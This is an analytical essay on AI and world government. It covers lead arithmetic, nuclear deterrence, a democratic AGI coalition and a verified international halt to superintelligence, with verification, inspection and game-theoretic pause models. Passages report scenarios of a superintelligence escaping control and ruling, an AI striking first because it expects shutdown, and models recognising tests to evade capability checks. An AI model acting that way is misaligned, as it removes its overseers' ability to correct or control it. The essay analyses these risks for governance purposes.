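*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes two routes to global government. In the first, concentration, one country or alliance grows far stronger than all the others combined. In the second, agreement, the major powers accept stronger global institutions because they need to manage explosive progress and stop racing one another. A project that turns into a government is an example of concentration, while the Baruch Plan was an attempt at agreement. The routes can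 overlap, since a government may sign a treaty mainly because it expects to lose the race. Either way, AI could help the resulting constitution last for an extremely long time.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The step from an intelligence explosion to a decisive advantage depends on how a lead in time becomes a lead in capability. Suppose that capability doubles at regular intervals and that a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader on the same path. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's, is then

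2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

The follower in this example is just as good at research as the leader. The ratio between them stays the same while the doubling time is constant, but it rises when progress speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that follow the curve e^(t²), one of them one unit of time ahead. The leading economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times when *t* is 1 and about 150 times when *t* is 2.

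The significance of a 64-fold lead depends on what is doubling. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that bigger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training were together equivalent to increasing training computation thirtyfold every year. At that rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to a factor of √30, or about 5.5. They also estimate that GPT-4 used about ten million times as much effective computation as GPT-2, released four years earlier. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5.5 is only about a tenth of the gap between those two models, and a factor of 64 is about a quarter of it. A 64-fold lead in effective computation would give a project a clearly better model, but perhaps not one that could disarm a great power, and it would be far less dangerous than having 64 times as many weapons.

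Weapons come from factories, which take longer to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which automated factories build more factories, doubling their number about every two and a half years. At that pace, a six-month lead gives the leader only 15% more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could eventually double within months or faster, noting that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But an intelligence explosion would begin with the factories that already exist, so a leader far ahead in research could for a while be barely ahead in usable military equipment.

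A fixed lead also runs out if progress slows as it approaches some physical limit, because a follower six months behind reaches that limit six months after the leader. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage within six months, stop the follower from continuing, or widen its lead.

### How far ahead the leaders are

In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, that American AI companies led Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States had about seven times China's computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one.

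Reports differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is growing. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September that Chinese companies were catching up by using their limited computing power more efficiently. American agencies had accused six of them of training on American models, though analysts thought this only partly explained their progress. Two months later, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on such copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

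At the rate of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025, a lead of six to nine months means having about 5.5 to 13 times as much effective computation. No single project has this lead alone. Wang counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the leading American companies, all subject to American law. For one project to become a world government, either a company would have to pull well ahead of its American rivals or the American government would have to combine them.

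Parrack argues that the advantage in computing power matters more than the lead in months. As AI takes over AI research, a country with nine times the computing power can run about nine times as many AI researchers, and many more experiments at once. Its rival would then fall further behind every month, and the table would understate the danger. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs apart. If four American companies had equal shares, each would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as China, but far less than nine times.

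A follower can also catch up by copying the leader. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI capabilities into those that China developed itself and those that came from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training on another model's outputs). A project close to superintelligence could prevent distillation by keeping its best model secret, and its rivals would then have to steal the weights. A successful theft would close the gap between the models immediately, but a thief with a ninth of the computing power could run only about a ninth as many copies. Espionage therefore protects rivals better against a secret breakthrough than against a large advantage in chips.

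### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one state dominate the others. He argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's army is. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. The United States has also failed to get North Korea to disarm, despite being far richer and having thousands more warheads.

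Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than a rival cares about removing it.

To escape this situation, the leader would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose a country has 300 hidden weapons and each has an independent 99% chance of being destroyed. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker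 would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose launch plans by coin toss, which no intelligence could predict. Submarines could hide in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that such measures would create their own dangers.

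His argument is strong when the defender has had time to prepare. American missile defences seem to be one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that travels under them. But Russia unveiled it in 2018, sixteen years after the United States left the treaty that had limited those defences. A government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months. The leader in AI would also be short of time, though. Fearon stresses that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people have built the factories, made thousands of small decisions about production and taught an army to use it.

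Nuclear deterrence also leaves much of the world unprotected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and more than half of the world's people live in other countries. Some of those countries have nuclear-armed allies, but Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons. A leader that dominated all such states would rule more people than any empire in history, though it would not be a world government.

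Even nuclear powers might lose their influence without being invaded. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the first country to claim resources in space could come to dwarf all others without attacking them or making them poorer. Nuclear threats would do little to prevent this, because in Fearon's auction few governments would bid high to stop a rival from building solar farms in space. If he is right that wealth cannot buy the surrender of a nuclear state, the result would be one giant state and a few small ones that still governed themselves.

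Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, since it could turn an enemy's generals or leaders against their own side. He considers this fanciful and warns that if we let ourselves imagine AGI with any power at all, no policy will look adequate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That is fair, but it does not tell us how probable AI mind control is.

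### Threats before the lead is complete

Rivals could act before the leader becomes too strong to stop. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. On this premise, either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to threaten or start a war while it still could.

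Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres might not end the programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Such a war could begin in Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

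Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about the race, whether or not they are right. He also thinks China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy them quickly. That would be sensible if AGI spreads as earlier technologies did, but disastrous for China if the first project can stop others from building their own.

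Rivals are least able to respond to an intelligence explosion that is fast and secret, because they might not notice it in time. But a fast explosion also gives the leading project the least time to turn research into factories and weapons. A slower one would let the project build up physical power, but would also let its rivals notice and give them time to threaten it. So the most plausible paths to world rule may be that the project wins without building much, for example by disabling its rivals' computer systems, or that its rivals see what is happening but cannot agree on what to do.

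### An AI that answers to nobody

All of this assumes that the project controls its own AI. Rendall and colleagues agree that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but warn that if a superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". The first step of MacAskill and Hadshar's argument would then fail while the others still held, and the AI would rule the world without any human having chosen it.

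Competition makes this more likely. Building AGI is faster without worrying about safety, so a race favors the least careful project. It also leaves less time for alignment research and encourages secrecy. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also describe a security dilemma between people and machines. People may fear that an AI is about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

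Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race will start one. A coalition of democracies that set out to build AGI first could have the same effect, even if its members wanted mainly to make AGI safe.

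A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the proposal, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argues that people would lose control even if alignment succeeded, because an AI that obeyed its masters but blocked every attempt to end human rule would already have taken over. This seems too strong. Constitutional courts also block some things that voters and governments want, but we do not usually say that judges rule the country, partly because people can amend the constitution or replace the judges. Similarly, the project's board would still be in charge if it could change the AI's instructions or switch it off. The commenter would be right if the board gave up those powers to make the AI's protection of human rule permanent.

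### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar ask what kind of project would be best if it might end up ruling the world. They stress that other considerations could outweigh their answers. For example, they admit that a government has fewer checks on its power than a company does and might be worse at keeping AI under control.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) prefer a government-led project because companies were not designed to hold political power. If a company aligned its AGI to the chief executive, that person could become a dictator. Even if the company's rules survived, its largest shareholders would in effect rule the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version objects that democracies are also untested, because their officials have never had the opportunity to seize so much power so quickly.

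They propose involving several governments. For illustration, they assume a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to cooperate to do it, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This treats the four as independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. Suppose that one time in ten such a movement raises each leader's chance to 60%, and that the chance is otherwise about 16%. The average is still roughly 20%, but the chance that all four want autocracy rises to about 1.3%, roughly eight times as high.

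The calculation also depends on how many governments a would-be autocrat needs. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president might be able to seize the project alone, and the chance would return to 20% regardless of the treaty's voting rules.

The project's likely members are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each leads in AI, is a close ally of the leading country or is essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for leaving the rest of the world out of the project's government. The first is that the United States would probably refuse to share power so widely and might go ahead alone.

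Their second reason is that a global democracy would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Comparing these ratios may be a reasonable way to estimate how many moral views the voters hold, but it is a bad way to measure fairness, because by that measure taking the vote from more than seven billion people is no worse than reducing a committee of ten dictators to one.

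Their third reason is that a global democracy might be more likely to choose an authoritarian government. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of having either a strong leader or the army run their country. In the countries likely to join the project, the figure was 31%.

The survey offers weaker support than it appears to. In Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), the median across all 24 countries is 31%, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% figure is probably an average weighted by population, which India heavily influences. Weighting is reasonable for estimating how a single world electorate would vote, but people who approve of a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, only 1% in Greece, Israel and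 Spain proposed replacing it, and even fewer did elsewhere. Authoritarianism also has some support among the likely members, since 38% of Americans under 30 approved of at least one of the two authoritarian systems.

### Votes and deadlines

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, larger for larger countries. Equal votes for every country would give a person in a very small state at least a hundred times as much influence as an American. If votes were proportional to today's populations, the United States would have about 45% among the eight likely members, so it would need at least one partner for a simple majority.

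The voting shares would be fixed because AGI could make very rapid population growth possible, through digital people or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, a country could take over by growing fastest. For example, if two countries started with 100 million people each and one grew to a billion, it would have 91% of their combined votes. Fixed shares would prevent this, but each citizen of the larger country would then have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it. A limit on how quickly a country's share could rise would give the others time to react, but a patient country could still eventually gain control.

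Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the same problem exists inside each country. A faction that multiplied quickly could win its country's elections and so control that country's fixed share of the votes. If similar factions won in several member states, the project would lose the independence between governments that was supposed to protect it.

All these rules would be temporary. The members would agree in advance to renegotiate after a set number of years, when they would know more and have AGI to help them. The model is Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969, and these took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

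MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so four years could bring as much change as forty do now, and the interim rules might govern the most important decisions. Intelsat's members also had alternatives. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later competed with it, which helped push it into privatization in 2001. An AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage would have no competitors, and whoever benefited from the interim rules could refuse to change them.

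### What outsiders have agreed to

The eight likely members contain about 9% of the world's people, and the other 91% would have no vote. MacAskill and Hadshar propose that non-member countries receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty. Their reason is mostly practical. Countries that fear a world government might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack, and generous terms would make this less likely.

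These assurances are hard to reconcile with another of MacAskill's aims. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that most of the gains would come from a project that had a monopoly on developing AGI and kept the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. To keep its monopoly, the project would have to prevent outsiders from building AGI. If an outside country tried, the project would have to give up either its monopoly or its promise to respect that country's sovereignty. An honest assurance would therefore have to make an exception for countries that try to build AGI. Outsiders would also need a reason to believe the rest of the assurance, because the project could break its word without consequences unless something, perhaps the AI itself, prevented it.

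A country that accepts benefits from the project does not thereby consent to be ruled by it. It might take free medicines because refusing them would leave its people worse off and change nothing else. In Aschenbrenner's version of the bargain, which Amadori and colleagues quote, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that China could not win, when "their only option is to come to the table". Hobbes would have counted China's acceptance as consent, as he did submission to a conqueror, but Kant's objection to forcing states into a union applies directly to such a deal.

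A treaty is evidence of what outsiders want if they sign it before the project has a decisive lead, when they can still refuse its terms, withhold materials and equipment, or build AI of their own. It is very little evidence once the project can overrule them. If MacAskill and Hadshar want consent as well as calm, the project would have to negotiate with outsiders at the start and give them a say in any decision to use force against them, though legitimate authority may require more.

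People in the member countries might not have consented either. They would have elected governments that joined a research project, perhaps to cure diseases or to keep up with China. If the project became a world government because its AI improved faster than expected, they could end up ruling the other 91% without having voted on it.

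## A verified international halt to superintelligence

MacAskill and Hadshar want a coalition of democracies to build AGI first and share the benefits. Another way to stop one project from ruling everyone would be for all states to agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to control it. Hobbes thought such promises were worthless without a common power to enforce them. This agreement would test whether states can keep their promises without such a power if each can check what the others are doing.

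The fullest draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so a ban that left out even one capable country would not be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet willing to sign.

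### What the draft would forbid

AI improves when developers use more computing power or find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict both, because progress in one could make up for limits on the other. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance |
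| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models that companies had already built, though people could still use them. The ban's proposers would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

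Within 120 days, owners would have to put every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models.

The ban on research is more controversial. It would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. The computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today, and people would eventually be able to train dangerous AI on consumer computers.

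### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would collect declarations and coordinate inspections, and both governments would also use their own intelligence agencies. The council could amend the agreement for every member without the consent of members outside the council. The United States and China would therefore remain in anarchy with each other, while the other members would be part of a hierarchy on this one issue. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies facing an urgent common threat.

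Any member could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Both council members would have to approve it, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas Baruch had refused to allow a veto over punishment. A refusal would itself be a warning, but the other government would have to decide what to do without seeing the site.

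Punishments would begin with extra monitoring, surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. These measures could also be used against countries that had never signed.

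A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If countries could leave as freely as Britain left the European Union, they could lawfully take the means of building superintelligence with them. This requirement partly solves that problem.

### Monitoring known data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months.

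| Layer | How it works | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | A supplier or owner may have tampered with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | Small jobs could hide within the margin of error |
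| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | A project may have few staff, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. In practice, some layers would fail together. A small military project with loyal staff could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, leaving national intelligence and three technical layers that engineers have not finished building. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until those layers have had much more research and testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need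 far less preparation.

Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. It is harder to check that a running model is not doing forbidden AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, but that judgement becomes less reliable the longer governments wait.

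If monitoring fails at a declared site, inspectors can have the power switched off. This is crude but reliable, provided they know where the chips are.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI needs less computing power. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors.

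A hidden data centre is detectable mainly by its electricity use and cooling equipment, which are less conspicuous in smaller centres. The last column below uses the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Size in H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually heavy cooling equipment for the building's size | About a day |
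| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below that size. Records of chip sales can also help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

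These results apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even the smallest of these could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 300 times the draft's limit and 100 times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Verification could still slow a cheating government by forcing it to use far fewer chips than it would openly, but it could not yet guarantee that the government was keeping to the limit.

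The estimate of what satellites can find depends on one study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more. A large secret site would also need builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

### Research that fits in a small room

Much AI research uses so little equipment that no known method could detect it. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would let anyone own twice that much computing power without declaring it.

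Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger clusters. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run and look for methods that were unknown before the halt. This would stop cheats from exploiting a secret discovery on monitored clusters, though they could still do so at a hidden site.

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research, including search warrants, auditors inside AI companies, sting operations and automated reviews of code. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. But the same methods could help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate science.

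Making the research illegal might slow it more than catching violators would, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold fall in computing needs that now takes one year would take ten.

This estimate depends on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any scientists who might report it or refuse to join.

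### Inspectors, spies and the test ban of 1963

Inspection can also expose secrets that a country has good reason to keep. An inspector at a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or steal the weights. A register of every large cluster would give rivals a list of targets. Henry Wallace raised the same objection in 1946 to asking the Soviet Union for its atomic secrets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips concentrated in a few places are easier to disable.

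Engineers may be able to keep the contents of the computers secret during inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and have a secure facility check the original data against the owner's declarations, without reading the data themselves. The device would not hide the location of a declared data centre or help inspectors find an undeclared one.

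The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over nuclear tests. Instruments in one country could detect atmospheric explosions in another, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

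Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three visits a 3% chance. Neither number of visits would have deterred much cheating unless the inspectors had intelligence on where to go. The same is true of the 20 challenge inspections in the AI draft. If a country had 2,000 buildings that might contain a small AI cluster, 20 random visits would cover 1% of them.

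The two governments never agreed on a number, so in August 1963 they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting only the largest data centres, which satellites can see. That would be much easier to negotiate than a search for every group of 17 chips. But a single hidden project that built superintelligence could defeat the treaty's purpose, whereas one undetected underground test would hardly have changed the nuclear balance. A partial limit would delay superintelligence, but by less each year if algorithms kept improving.

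### When self-interest favours a halt

Governments can prefer a halt out of self-interest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that value survival, control over the future and the money they save by not racing. Its illustrative numbers give a country these payoffs before monitoring costs:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
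| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race, but each does better by advancing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without verification both end up with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. It is a harder problem than the stag hunt, in which hunters who trust one another have no reason to leave the hunt.

The result depends on how dangerous the countries think AI is. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Suppose instead that any further advance, by one country or both, carries the same chance of catastrophe, and that his other numbers stay the same. If that chance is above 34%, a country that expects its rival to pause does better to pause too, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Above 70%, it does better to pause even if its rival advances.

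A government that was frightened enough would therefore keep to a halt out of self-interest. If the risk of extinction were 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts believe, a government in this game would still gain by advancing in secret. They think a 10% risk should be enough to persuade governments to halt. It might persuade governments to sign an agreement, but those governments would still need a way to remove the temptation to cheat. Two governments with the same evidence may also disagree about the risk, and the less worried one is more likely to cheat.

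### How long an agreement could last

Gan mainly asks how long verification can make cheating unprofitable. One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

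If both countries pause but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, the gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later can close the gap faster because it has more computing power. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has that long to notice and restart its own programme.

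If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, while one who escapes gets 3.2. Pausing is worth 2.5, so cheating does not pay if

*m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

As *w* shrinks, monitoring has to be more intensive. In the model, monitoring at a rate of *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. A country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will not accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate the leader needs at least 6.9 months' warning. It has less than this after month 18.9, so the agreement can no longer hold.

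| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

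Each row changes the baseline separately, so the extensions to months 25.5 and 31.8 cannot be added together. Matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation worth more, so the countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to spend more on inspectors. Cheaper monitoring lets them afford twice as many discoveries, so the leader can manage with half as much warning. A country that started cheating after month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

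Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The shrinking warning time is a more general result, because it depends on growing computing power and not on those payoffs. It is a problem for long pauses such as the one in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop for five years. The warning time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, so the MIRI draft has a partial remedy in letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

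In the model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits gives inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is far too often if one success could be a catastrophe. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

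Fear of catastrophe can also weaken deterrence. In one version of Gan's model, racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

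### Limiting capability instead of computation

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement to limit how capable AI models may become. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a capability limit would also cover models that had improved through more efficient algorithms.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that their measure can be gamed. Scher also warns that AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so inspectors can use a capability test score as a reason to investigate but not to determine whether a company has kept to the rules.

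Companies can also evade any single measure by improving whatever it leaves out. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on capability has the further disadvantage that a company can test a model only after training has begun. The two limits might work better together, with inspectors counting chips beforehand and testing models afterwards. An agreement among companies would still need governments to bind a company that refused to join.

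### After the inspectors find something

Verification can replace much of the trust that a halt would otherwise need. If American inspectors could monitor the chips in a Chinese data centre, the American government would not have to believe a Chinese promise about it, and the same would be true in reverse. Some trust would still be necessary, since neither government could be sure that the other had no hidden site.

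A verified halt would still need enforcement. Baker and colleagues treat verification and enforcement as separate tasks, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation. North Korea's nuclear programme shows that detecting a violation may not end it. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite UN Security Council sanctions. In 2025 Israel and the United States went beyond sanctions and bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

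The United States and China together could probably force most countries to comply with a halt to AI, because they could cut off chips and, if necessary, destroy a data centre. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power. Fearon argues that a state able to destroy an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade. His argument also applies to bombing that state's data centres, though less strongly, because a limited strike does not threaten the government's survival.

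The safer response to cheating, as in Gan's model, is for the other country to restart its own programme. A government that cheats then loses the benefits of the halt, so each side can enforce the agreement without a higher authority. But this punishment brings back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. It also does little to deter a government that expects to win the race or to finish before anyone notices.

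Scher and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which each government could shut down the other's chips remotely, or new chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licences. Part of the punishment would then not depend on a government's willingness to go to war or restart the race.

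## Commitments enforced by machines

Machines might enforce a treaty, for example through chips that stop working without several governments' approval. If machines could enforce states' promises, states might not need the common power that Hobbes thought necessary, at least for promises about AI.

### Why a strong state might want to bind itself

Suppose two states share 100 units of wealth, with 55 for A and 45 for B. A war would destroy half of the wealth and give each side an even chance of taking the rest, so each would expect to get 25. Both prefer peace. But A is about to build AI that would let it take 95 units without a fight. A promises not to use it this way. Once A has the AI, however, it will have 55 if it keeps the promise and 95 if it breaks it, so B expects to be left with 5. B does better by attacking now. Each state then expects 25, when they could have had 55 and 45 if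 B had been able to believe A.

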